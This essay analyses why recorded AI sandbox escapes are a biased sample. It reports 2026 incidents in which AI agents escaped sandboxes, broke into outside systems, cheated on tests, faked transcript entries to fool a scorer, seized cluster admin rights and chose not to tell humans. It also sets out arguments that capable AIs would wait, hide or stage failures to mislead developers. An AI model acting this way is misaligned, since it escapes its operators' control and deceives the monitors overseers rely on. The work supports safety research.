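# Why the AI escapes we know about tend to be the failed ones

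## What counts as an escape, a success and a sighting

An AI escape occurs when an AI system acts outside the technical boundary that its operators set, for example by reaching the internet from a sealed test environment. Several AI developers disclosed escapes in 2026. Researchers and forecasters now use these cases to judge how often AI systems escape and how far they get, but the cases include only escapes that somebody noticed.

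Suppose a laboratory tests two AI agents on the same night, each inside a computer environment with no permitted connection to the outside, and both get out. The noisy agent sends a burst of traffic to an address on a watch list, which sets off an alarm. An engineer stops it within minutes, and the laboratory publishes an account. The quiet agent leaves through a software server that the laboratory trusts, finds the answer to its test question on the open web and submits it. The scoring program marks the test as passed, and nobody reads the log. Anyone who later compiles a history of AI escapes will find only the noisy agent's case from that night, and may conclude that escaping AIs get caught, even though one of the two did not.

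Statisticians call this a selection effect, a distortion that arises when something related to what we want to measure has filtered the cases we see. How badly it distorts the real record is an empirical question, but answering it requires defining some terms first, because "escape" and "success" each cover several different things.

### Agents, sandboxes, runs and transcripts

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as able to use tools, create files, act on the web and delegate work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) treats this ability to act as the important difference from earlier generative models. The ability also makes escape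 a practical concern, because a program that only returns text to one reader has very few means of escaping.

A sandbox is a confined environment where an agent can work without affecting anything important outside it. Operators build one mostly by cutting off the agent's internet access and limiting which files it can open. OpenAI, for instance, runs its cybersecurity tests in a sandbox separate from its internal systems and the public internet.

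An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and an evaluation run is one attempt at a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common kind, the capture-the-flag challenge, in which testers hide secret information on another machine in a fictional network and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. Each run leaves a transcript, which is the stored record of the instructions, the model's written reasoning, the commands it issued and the results. Developers accumulate huge numbers of transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, and found six in which they had used it to break into real organisations. This kind of search, through stored logs for events that nobody noticed at the time, is called a retrospective search.

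### Escape and loss of control

The definition of escape does not depend on whether the AI system "meant" to get out. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, likewise counts any action aimed at something outside the set of resources the operator has sanctioned as an out-of-scope attempt, regardless of intent. He records a blocked attempt if the boundary holds, in which case the run continues, and an escape if the action has an effect outside the set.

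It is useful to keep attempts separate from outcomes. An attempt consists of actions that would cross the boundary if they worked, and the outcome is what those actions achieved. How often agents try depends largely on the agents, while how often they get through depends largely on the containment, so the two rates can differ widely. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and carried one out in 3.

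Some real cases are hard to classify. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported, covering those six runs, the models did not break through any barrier, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. The operators intended the environment to be sealed and thought it was, so these count as escapes, though they fit the definition imperfectly. A case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, does not count. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. It exceeded its permissions without crossing a technical boundary. Bouke, who defines the boundary by permission, includes the case in his list of incidents.

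Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, describes a stranger variant. A coding agent stays in its sandbox but writes a configuration file there, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later runs the command in that file. Anyone who counts escapes has to decide whether cases like these qualify, and the total depends on those decisions.

Loss of control is a state, rather than an event, in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot stop or correct it. Writers disagree about how bad things must be before the term applies. For Bengio and colleagues, the system must be outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the term when the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the unwanted outcomes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence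 for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a much lower bar, counting control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour.

Whether loss of control has already happened depends on the definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the International AI Safety Report's definition with the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". One of its examples is a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This is arguably loss of control under the European definition but plainly not under the Safety Report's, since the humans easily regained control. The playbook proposes three degrees instead: "deviation" (some harm,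 fairly easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, hard but possible to contain) and "strict" loss of control (permanent and as severe as human extinction). The escapes disclosed in 2026 belong at the bottom of that scale.

Safety engineers use "loss of control" in an older and broader sense. They consider control lost whenever a system operates outside its safety constraints, so every escape is a loss of control by definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this tradition to AI.

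On the narrower meaning, an escape and a loss of control can each happen without the other. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a pre-release model after the model got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The model had escaped, but OpenAI could still stop it. People might also hand so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back, even if no system ever crosses a boundary. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control.

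### Six things that success can mean

People who say that an escape succeeded may have any of these in mind:

- The agent crossed the boundary.
- It reached and affected systems outside.
- It completed the task it was working on.
- It stayed unnoticed, for a time or for good.
- It kept running after somebody tried to shut it down.
- It gained power on a large scale, enough that people could not take it back.

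One of Anthropic's three incidents met some of these criteria but not others. An internal research model could not reach the fictional target in its capture-the-flag challenge, so it scanned roughly 9,000 targets online and broke into one company's application with basic techniques. Later in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the machine was real and unconnected with the exercise, and it stopped. It had crossed the boundary, though the way out had been left open, and reached a real outside system, but it abandoned the task. The company did not detect the intrusion, which was discovered only when Anthropic searched its own transcripts. Nobody tried to shut the model down, so that criterion was not tested, and the model gained no lasting power over anything. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether the escape succeeded.

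The last two meanings worry people most, and the evidence for them comes from experiments. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the field in February 2026 and found persistence against shutdown only in certain laboratory settings. In one study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the model copied them to new servers. Bengio and colleagues judged the gap between such demonstrations and robust persistence to be large.

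### Failed or successful, seen or unseen

Any attempt falls into one of four cells, once somebody has fixed what success means.

| | Somebody noticed | Nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|
| **The attempt failed** | A blocked or quickly stopped attempt. Can enter the public record. | A blocked attempt in a log that nobody read. Absent from the record. |
| **The attempt succeeded** | An escape that somebody discovered during or after the event. Can enter the public record. | An escape that left no trace, or none that anyone followed up. Absent from the record. |

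A public record can draw only on the left-hand column. The share of failures in that column depends heavily on how we define success. If success includes staying unnoticed for good, the lower left cell is empty and every escape anyone has heard of is a failed one. That would be true by definition, so we would learn nothing about AI systems from it.

If success instead means having an effect outside the boundary, most incidents in the public record are successes. Of the 22 incidents that Bouke audited, 20 had such an effect, and the other two were designed experiments whose effects could not leave the sandbox. Bouke's explanation is that developers write incident reports after something has happened, so they describe the attempt that worked and don't say how many the boundary stopped. Blocked attempts harm nobody outside, and developers rarely publicize them.

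So known escapes do tend to be ones that failed to stay hidden, but on present evidence they don't tend to be ones that failed to cross the boundary. In the invented example, both agents got out, and the noisy one failed only to hide. The same care applies to the remark by Bengio and colleagues that models showing control-undermining behaviour "typically fail in basic ways or are detected". They were describing laboratory settings, where researchers keep full transcripts, so the remark is more trustworthy there than it would be for the world at large. Still, their examples could not have included a model that neither failed nor attracted notice.

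### From event to record

An escape becomes a known incident by way of four steps, and it can drop out at any of them.

An escape can be sighted only if it leaves a trace. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve kinds of trace that an uncontrolled AI system might leave, including odd outbound network connections, leaked keys in public code repositories and transcripts that users post online. Developers and cloud providers hold many of the most informative traces, such as internal usage logs, and independent monitors cannot access them. Outsiders can also see less as agents move from cloud services to machines their owners run themselves.

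The next step is detection, when someone notices that something irregular happened. An event's detection probability is the chance that someone notices that kind of event, and it may differ between failed and successful attempts. A trace can go unnoticed for months. One Claude case from January 2026 lay in storage until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Retrospective searches matter because they move events from the right-hand column of the table to the left.

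The next step is attribution, in which somebody must establish that a particular AI system was the cause. In another of the Anthropic incidents, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of software written in Python. PyPI's own security systems caught the irregularity and removed the package after roughly an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic linked the package to an AI model later, when it reviewed its own transcripts in July. Attribution can also come after an incident is made public. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent five days before OpenAI named its own models as the source.

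The last step is disclosure, which the developer largely controls. Anthropic published a week after starting its July review. According to Bouke, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and disclosed it 44 days after that, on 24 September. The law has begun to limit developers' control over disclosure. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. Whether a given escape must be reported again depends on how loss of control is defined.

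The delay can mislead even specialists. In a paper dated 23 June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that they could not validate their methods against real-world incidents because nobody had confirmed any. The agent had reached the Australian portal five days earlier, and the first of Anthropic's incidents went back to April. It is debatable whether those events amount to loss of control, but they include unexpected external connections, one of the traces the paper lists.

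Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event happens per year, per run or per system. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 give a rate of about one in 23,500, but this counts only the escapes that were found.

Resolution is the ruling on a forecasting question's outcome, made under rules written in advance. If the rules require a public report, a question about whether an AI system will escape in a given year can resolve "no" even if one escaped without being publicly reported.

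## Would an AI able to escape be seen trying?

In the invented example of the two agents, luck decided which one set off the alarm. According to an argument that predates all the incidents of 2026, skill would usually decide this, because the better an AI system is at escaping, the less likely anyone is to see it try. If so, the known escapes are least informative about the most capable systems.

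### The argument from waiting

The argument goes like this:

1. An AI system has some aim that it could pursue better outside its boundary, and people would stop it if they saw it trying to get out.
2. The system can judge its chances of getting out and staying out.
3. A failed attempt costs the system a lot, because people will shut it down, retrain it or strengthen the containment. Waiting costs little, so the system waits until its chances are good.
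4. The abilities that improve its chances, such as skill at hacking and knowledge of how people monitor it, also help it hide.
5. Capable systems therefore make few attempts, and most of those succeed unseen. The attempts that people do see come from systems that misjudged their chances, were careless or did not care about being seen.

Some arithmetic makes the third step more precise. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt would succeed today, *q* the chance that it would succeed later, and *s* the chance that the system, or a successor with the same aim, will still be around to try later. If a failed attempt rules out any further attempts and the system doesn't mind delay, waiting is better whenever *s* × *q* is greater than *p*. For example, if the chance of success is 10% today and 60% in a year, waiting is better if *s* is above one in six.

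Most people who have debated this argument were thinking of an attempt to take over the world, where failure would be ruinous for the system. An agent that escapes a sandbox to look up a test answer risks much less, so it has less reason to wait.

### Kokotajlo's narrow band

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that people see and could learn from. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, used a stricter definition, in which the event had to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people, such as officials and AI researchers, who had been dismissive of existential risk from AI. In his example, a system about as smart as a very smart human politician escapes and tries to take over the world, but takes over only North Korea before somebody stops it.

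Kokotajlo thought scenarios like this implausible. Below some level of ability, a system can't do the kind of damage that frightens people. Above some higher level, it is "too smart to fail at takeover if it tried". He believed that the range between these levels is very narrow, and that a system within it would probably realise where it stood and wait. The most likely exception he could think of was a system with little to gain from waiting, which might gamble on a 1% chance of success and get part of the way. He gave such a case a probability of about 5%.

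The width of the band depends on what counts as alarming. One commenter pointed out to Kokotajlo that even COVID-19 would probably miss his bar for a warning about existential risk from pandemics. The commenter also asked whether the band is narrow for humans, since almost nobody can take over a country but plenty of people can kill or terrify others. Kokotajlo largely conceded the point and agreed that the dispute was about where to set the bar. He added that a series of smaller events could persuade most sceptics just as well as a single shock, and was much more likely to happen.

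This concession matters for the escapes of 2026, none of which came anywhere near taking over a country. Kokotajlo's original argument gives a reason to expect no half-successful takeovers, but that reason doesn't extend to sandbox escapes, several of which people have now seen.

### Do all the systems want the same thing?

The commenter who questioned the bar expected a lot of visible misconduct, with AI employees embezzling, assistants threatening and manipulating their users, and AI soldiers deserting. These systems would try to cover it up, and some would succeed for a while. But concealment keeps an event off the record only if it lasts, so a deception that works for a year and then comes to light is both a success and a known case.

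Unless every misbehaving system wanted world power, people would also see kinds of misbehaviour other than failed bids for it. The commenter put the chance that they would all want it at perhaps 10 to 20%. Evan Hubinger, in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, thought that AI systems would probably be much more alike than this estimate implies. Training an advanced model costs far more than running one, so whoever trains the first will run many copies of it. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license the model than to build their own, and those that do compete will copy a method that has already worked. Developers will also use each model to help build the next. Hubinger concluded that either all the advanced systems of a given period would be trustworthy or none would.

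If none were, he expected no warning. A deceptive system might have to act too soon if a rival could move first, or if its developers could replace it with a model that had other aims. Neither matters when its rivals and successors all share its aims. In the arithmetic above, *s* then stays close to one however often developers swap models. The systems can all wait and act together at the best moment.

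A critic in the discussion below Hubinger's post doubted several steps in this argument. The critic argued that similar training methods need not produce similar aims, since developers adapt their models to very different tasks, and that humans fail to coordinate even though they are built alike. The critic also saw no reason why a system able to deceive could also hide its deception. Hubinger replied that developers would catch a clumsy deceiver during training and not release it. They disagreed partly about the term "warning shot", which the critic would have applied to that catch and Hubinger reserved for obvious real-world harm from a deployed model.

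Another participant argued that warnings could fail to appear even if AI improves smoothly. Taking over the world is one skill, deceiving people is another, and knowing whether a takeover would work is a third. If the last two mature first, no system will try until it is likely to win. A ship's crew planning a mutiny behaves this way, keeping quiet until the captain is weak enough. The critic accepted that this might hold for takeovers, but not for lesser misdeeds, and gave rough probabilities for four grades of warning shot:

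- 95% for minor events that do some damage, such as a cleaning robot that sweeps dust under the rug knowing that its owner would disapprove;
- 90% for acts comparable to crimes, such as embezzlement by an AI system in charge of a company;
- 60% for major harm, such as an AI system that blows up a building after hiding its plan from its own designers;
- 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world.

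These figures assume no sudden jump in ability. They also assume that AI systems able to do each kind of damage are doing a significant amount of the world's work before anyone has worked out how to control them.

The break-ins of 2026 arguably reached the second grade, since a person who did the same things could face prosecution. So the critic was right to expect visible misconduct well short of a takeover attempt. No event has yet tested the claim about takeovers, which Hubinger and Kokotajlo stressed most.

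### Reasons to act early

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the strictest version of the no-warning view. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book about superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human. They argue that a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people switch it off at the last second, so any disaster that could serve as a warning must come from a much weaker system.

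Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would draw the right lesson from such a disaster. Suppose a terrorist tricks an AI model into helping build a bioweapon. The company that made the model could argue that the trick worked only because the model was too dumb to notice, and that the solution is a smarter model. They also don't expect alarm to grow in step with ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. In August 2025 they noted that models had already tried to escape, though only in a small fraction of runs and in contrived laboratory settings, and that the public had shown little concern.

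According to a counter-argument from 2026, companies now retrain and replace their models so often that a model may expect to lose its present aims before it is strong enough to take over. Such a model has little reason to be patient and might try something partial and clumsy, such as seizing a laboratory's computing power. Uneven ability makes such an attempt more likely, because a model that is superb at hacking but poor at something else it needs could easily overrate its chances.

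A model with a 10% chance of escaping today and a 60% chance in a year does better by acting now only if the chance that its aims will disappear within the year is greater than five in six. A chance that high is quite possible when companies release new models every few months. But it depends on whether each new model inherits the aims of the last, which Hubinger and his critic disputed. If it does, the old model loses nothing by being replaced and has no reason to hurry. Under the 2026 argument, a model confident that it could shape its successors' aims might also do that quietly instead of making a clumsy escape attempt.

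Competition between AI systems creates a similar pressure. A system that expects a stronger rival with different aims might rebel before it is ready, and people would then be on guard against all the others. The winner of an auction also tends to have overestimated what the prize was worth, which is called the winner's curse. Similarly, if many systems estimate their chances with some error, the first to act will tend to be the one that overestimated its chances the most, so the earliest failures would come from systems that are unusually bad at judging their chances.

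The retraining argument, which concerns models not yet strong enough to win, is compatible with the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, which concerns superintelligence. Both lead us to expect clumsy, visible attempts by weaker systems. They differ on how much people could learn from those attempts. A company can study why a hasty model tried to get out and how it got through, but it can infer very little from the number of hasty attempts about how many other systems are waiting.

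### Failures staged to mislead

The visible failures discussed so far have been mistakes or gambles. Simon Lermen has suggested that an AI system might also stage a failed takeover attempt to teach people the wrong lesson.

Lermen gives two examples of a staged takeover attempt. In one, developers notice that the model attempts a takeover only when its prompt lacks a certain instruction. They conclude that the instruction works and rely on it for a more powerful model, as the system intended. In the other, the system has already copied itself to outside servers when it stages its attempt. The alarmed developers pause their other training runs, which holds back competing AI projects while the hidden copies prepare the real takeover. Lermen's broader worry is that a very capable AI system could predict what people would conclude from its behaviour and act accordingly, whereas most sciences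 study things that do not know about the experiment.

To stage a failed escape, an AI system would have to predict how a frightened company would react, which is hard. The company might respond to an apparent takeover attempt by shutting everything down and searching every log, so a system that could already evade detection would usually be safer doing nothing. None of the 2026 incidents looks staged. The possibility matters mainly because it weakens the evidence that a safety measure works when the measure appears to have stopped a very capable system rather than a simple one. A milder form of the same problem arises in tests when a model can tell that it is being tested.

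### Agents that did not care who saw them

The best evidence on how capable agents treat the risk of being seen comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, co-wrote an independent investigation of the incident. In an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, she describes agents that don't fit the argument from waiting very well, because they were skilled and persistent but barely thought about people.

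The agents did put enormous effort into hiding their actions from an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts. They found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another, and Cotra's team found at least 96 transcripts with such false entries. When the agents had to get past a human check, they took simple precautions. For example, one agent gave a harmless-looking description to malicious code it submitted for inclusion in Hugging Face's software. Beyond that, they seldom planned even a step or two ahead for what people might do. On 19 July, agents built on a newer model gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters. They seem to have acted so conspicuously that OpenAI's security staff noticed and quickly shut them down.

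Cotra calls this indifference one of the most comforting features of the episode, but she doubts it will last. The same models work as chatbots, where they write poetry and give advice about people's mothers, so they understand humans quite well. The agents seem to have based their idea of the scorer on a published paper about the test. She thinks that if the paper had described people reading the transcripts, as METR's staff do, the agents would probably have worked just as hard to fool people.

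Nobody has been able to test this conjecture, because OpenAI withdrew the main model involved and lets no one run it. It is still reasonable, because the agents had already shown they could tamper with records and take turns to avoid interfering with each other. Watching a company's internal chat for signs of suspicion, or limiting how much traffic they sent, would not obviously have been harder.

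If the indifference ends, Cotra expects both the events and the evidence to change. Her main concern is a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on a company's own computers that no human launched and nothing monitors. She thought agents might already be able to set one up covertly and keep it going. If not, she thought they quite likely would be able to within six months unless security improved dramatically. Such a group could take computing power and corrupt the training data of later models without interacting with an outside company. Yet the July agents came to public notice because they attacked an outside company, and by Cotra's account that attack wasn't important to what they were trying to do.

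An investigation would also be harder. Cotra and her co-authors could not read all the transcripts themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe it held anything back, but they would have struggled to tell if it had. They could read the agents' reasoning in English, which may not be possible with future models. This is why Cotra says of the July incident that it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

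### Which premises the conclusion needs

The argument from waiting can support the strong conclusion that people will get no useful warning before an attempt succeeds, or the weaker one that the attempts people see are a biased sample of those that happen. These conclusions rest on different premises, and the weaker one is enough to make it hard to estimate how often AI systems escape.

Only the strong conclusion depends on AI systems sharing motives. If their motives differ, a single impatient system can raise the alarm, but the patient ones still go uncounted. In the transcripts of 1,200 July agents, Cotra's team found about half a dozen occasions when an agent considered telling a human what was going on, and every time it decided not to. The agents were less uniform in other ways, and some backed out of risky experiments that would have helped the rest. All of them came from one company,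 which had trained its models to cooperate, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how systems from different developers would act.

An agent without patience makes attempts early and often, including many with poor odds. Most present-day agents fit this description fairly well. The July agents each had a fixed budget, and an agent's run ended once it submitted an answer, so it could not wait years for a better chance. Later agents did find and build on messages that earlier ones had left, so a project could, in a crude way, continue after the agents working on it had stopped. Impatience removes much of the case for the strong conclusion but little of the case for the weak one, because an agent can be quiet without waiting, as the one in the invented example was.

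A system without foresight tries to escape whatever its chances. It may also fail in ways that a better planner would avoid, such as cutting the power to the machine it is running on. People would then see many failures before the first serious success, which is what those who hope for warning shots are counting on. A system with partial foresight tries when it judges its chances to be good, so the winner's curse applies, and the visible failures come disproportionately from systems that were overconfident.

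Concealment is the premise that matters most for the public record. Without it, but with the other premises in place, capable systems still wait for a good opportunity, and the strong conclusion holds, but their successes are visible and enter the record. If concealment is the only premise left, the strong conclusion fails, but the record is still biased because concealed attempts are missing from it, whatever the systems want and however badly they plan.

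Concealment can also arise without any plan to deceive. Cotra describes how training could cause it. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the runs in which a model cheats, and the developer deletes those runs and trains on the rest. Training then rewards the cheating that the monitor missed, and the model drifts towards methods that the monitor cannot see. Something similar can happen when a company withdraws a model that misbehaved and trains another with a different method, because the new model may have the same problem without showing it.

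The commenter who replied to Kokotajlo in 2020 feared that developers would gradually stamp out every failure they could see and be left with only the patient, treacherous ones. Whether anyone heeded the warning would then depend on how willing people were to generalise from the failures already fixed. Cotra advises developers who catch a model cheating to find and repair the training task that encouraged it, and perhaps to restart training from a point before the cheating began.

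## How uneven detection distorts rates

If AI systems hide their successful escapes, the success rate in the public record will be too low. The size of the error depends on the chance that people notice a successful attempt divided by the chance that they notice a failed one.

### The odds formula

Suppose AI agents make 1,000 attempts to escape and 100 succeed, meaning they have some effect outside the boundary. If people detect 50% of the failed attempts and 5% of the successful ones, they will see 450 failures and 5 successes. Anyone who estimates the success rate from these 455 attempts will get 1.1%, when the true rate is 10%.

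The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If there are N attempts and a share r of them succeed, people see N × r × d_s successes and N × (1 − r) × d_f failures. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

odds of success among seen attempts = true odds × (d_s / d_f)

In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is one tenth, so the seen odds are 1 to 90. Someone who knew the ratio could work backwards to the true success rate without knowing either detection probability, but they would need d_s to estimate the number of successes. If both probabilities were 0.05, the record would show 45 failures and 5 successes, which gives the correct success rate but only a twentieth of the actual successes.

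An event reaches the public record only if somebody detects it, traces it to an AI system and discloses it. For public records, each detection probability in the formula therefore has to be multiplied by the chances of attribution and disclosure. If people notice half of all successful escapes, trace half of those to an AI system and disclose a fifth of what remains, the public hears of 5%.

Epidemiologists know this formula from case-control studies, which recruit people who already have a disease and compare them with people who don't. Such a study might include most of the sick people in a city and very few of the healthy ones, so the share of sick people in it doesn't show how common the disease is. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that this kind of sampling adds log(p1/p0) to the log odds, where p1 and p0 are the chances that the study includes a sick person and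 a healthy one. This is the formula above in logarithms. Without knowing p1 and p0, researchers can't recover the overall rate, but they can still estimate how much a risk factor such as smoking multiplies the odds. Similarly, if one AI model's true odds of escaping are twice another's, its seen odds will also be twice as high, however rarely people notice successes.

That holds only if the chance of being noticed depends on the outcome and not on which model made the attempt. The argument from waiting gives a reason to doubt this, since the abilities that help a system escape also help it hide. If a stronger model succeeds in half of its 1,000 attempts and hides so well that d_s falls to 0.005, people will see 250 failures and, on average, 2.5 successes, for an apparent success rate of 1.0%. The true rate has risen from 10% to 50%, but anyone comparing the two records would conclude that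 containment had slightly improved.

### When successes are easier to see

The distortion reverses when d_s is larger than d_f, which could easily happen. A sandbox may block thousands of attempts without anyone reading the log, but a company has strong reason to investigate when an AI agent has damaged its systems. The table shows how the same 1,000 attempts, 100 of them successful, would look under different assumptions.

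| Situation | d_f | d_s | Failures seen | Successes seen | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People notice both equally often | 0.5 | 0.5 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| Successes are quiet | 0.5 | 0.05 | 450 | 5 | 1.1% |
| Few people record failures | 0.02 | 0.5 | 18 | 50 | 74% |

Political scientists who count coups have the reverse problem. Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, compared existing datasets on Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia with regional scholarship, archives and memoirs. Western news sources invariably covered successful coups, as one would expect when a head of state has been removed. They were more likely to miss failed coups, and most likely to miss plots and rumours. The researchers still judged the data on successful and failed coups largely adequate, so the serious gap is in the data on plots.

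The effect of undetected plots on the success rate depends on whether a plot counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global registry that begins in 1945, lists 472 realized coups, 408 attempted ones and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% if conspiracies are left out and 41% if they count as failures. If the registry is missing half of all conspiracies, the true rate with conspiracies included is about 33%.

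Bouke's list of AI incidents leans the same way as the coup data, since it contains no blocked attempts from ordinary use.

Successful computer break-ins differ greatly in how and when they are discovered. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers intrusions that its security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, the attackers themselves told the victim 44% of the time, compared with 14% across all cases. The median intrusion lasted 14 days before anyone found it, but the median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found.

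So d_s is an average over different kinds of success. Suppose 20 of the 100 successful escapes do obvious damage and people notice 95% of those, while the other 80 are quiet and people notice 2% of them. People will then see 19 destructive escapes and one or two quiet ones, which makes d_s about 0.21. That is below the d_f of 0.5 in the first example but ten times the d_f of 0.02 in the last row of the table. More than nine in ten of the successes people see are destructive, although only a fifth of all the successes are. A history compiled from them would give the wrong idea of what a successful escape looks like, even if the errors in the success rate happened to cancel.

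Known escapes could also be mostly failures simply because most escapes fail. If the true success rate is 10%, failures will outnumber successes in the record unless successes are at least nine times as likely to be noticed. A record of mostly failures therefore doesn't prove distortion without evidence about the detection rates d_s and d_f.

### When nobody has seen a success

Under stricter definitions of success, there may be no recorded cases outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, found systems resisting shutdown only in laboratory settings. The odds formula is of little use here, because the seen odds are zero whatever the detection ratio. We can still ask how many successes could have occurred without anyone seeing one.

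The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If μ is the expected number of successful escapes over some period and d_s is the probability that people see each one, the expected number they see is μ × d_s, and the chance that they see none is exp(−μ × d_s). This chance falls to 5% when μ × d_s reaches about 3. If people have seen no successes, the 95% upper bound on μ is therefore about 3/d_s, which is 3 if they see every success and 60 if they see 5% of them.

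Medical researchers use a version of this called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that, for samples of more than 30, if none of *n* patients has a certain side effect, the upper limit for its probability is 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to a population that reports no burglaries, assuming that people report truthfully. The rule depends on an assumption of this kind, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. When people detect only a fraction d_s of events, the limit becomes 3/(*n* × d_s). If no successes are seen in 10,000 test runs, the limit is 0.03% per run when people detect every success and 0.6% when they detect one in twenty.

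A 95% bound of 60 means that if the expected number of successes were above 60, there would have been less than a 5% chance of a record containing none. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance of fewer than 60 successes.

The bound also assumes that successes happen, and come to light, independently of one another, which may not be true of AI escapes. Many copies of one agent can use the same hole in a sandbox, and a search that finds one escape will probably find the rest. Anthropic's six runs, for example, made up only three incidents. If successes come in groups of ten that are discovered or missed together, the bound of 60 applies to groups, and there could have been 600 successful escapes.

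Ecologists have studied the same problem at wind farms, where turbines kill birds and bats. A search may find no carcasses of a rare species because few animals died, scavengers took the bodies, or the bodies fell where nobody looked. Staff at many sites run experiments to measure the chance that a search finds a given carcass. Dalthorp, Huso and colleagues (2014) point out in *Evidence of Absence Software User Guide* that finding no carcasses is convincing evidence that few animals died when that chance is close to 100%, but cannot rule out many deaths when it is low.

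Huso, Dalthorp and Dail (2015), in *Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed*, found that their upper bound on deaths hardly depended on what they had assumed beforehand when the detection probability was above about 0.45. Below about 0.15, the bound clearly depended on those assumptions and on how precisely they had measured the detection probability. These thresholds may not apply to AI escapes, but a d_s of 0.05 would be well inside the range where the estimate depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

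### How much silence counts for

A Bayesian compares how likely we were to detect no successful escapes last year under different hypotheses. Suppose the expected number of successful escapes was ten under the first hypothesis and zero under the second. Under the second, we were certain to detect none. Under the first, if d_s is 0.05, the chance of detecting none was exp(−0.5), or 0.61. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of the first at 38%, down from 50%.

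If d_s is 0.9, the chance of silence under the first hypothesis is exp(−9), about one in 8,000, and the same person should almost completely abandon that hypothesis. Absence of evidence is therefore evidence of absence in both cases, though it is weak evidence when detection is poor.

For any fixed d_s, seeing no successful escapes can lower the probability that there were many, or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, because the factor exp(−μ × d_s) is never greater than one. If escaped systems hide perfectly, d_s is zero, and seeing none is not evidence for or against them. Any reason to believe in such systems has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of how well AI models can hide.

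Several years without a detected success are stronger evidence that successes are rare than one such year, but only up to a point if nobody knows how good detection is. Suppose an analyst thinks d_s is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.005 and wants to test the hypothesis that ten successes are expected each year. Under that hypothesis, the chance of detecting none is 48% over one year and still 39% over five. The first silent year is enough to dismiss the possibility that successes are common and detection is good. Further silence is likely if successes are common and detection is terrible, so the analyst learns more by checking the monitoring than by waiting another year.

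### Why the count alone is not enough

Detection probability can't be estimated from a record of reported events alone, however long the record is. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) explains why. In the standard model, events occur at some true rate λ and each has a probability *p* of being reported. The number of reported events then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ × *p*, so the reports can be used to estimate the product but not λ or *p* separately. Five reported successes could be five out of five, 5% of a hundred or 1% of five hundred. Full reporting always fits the data, and so does any lower reporting probability if the true rate is correspondingly higher.

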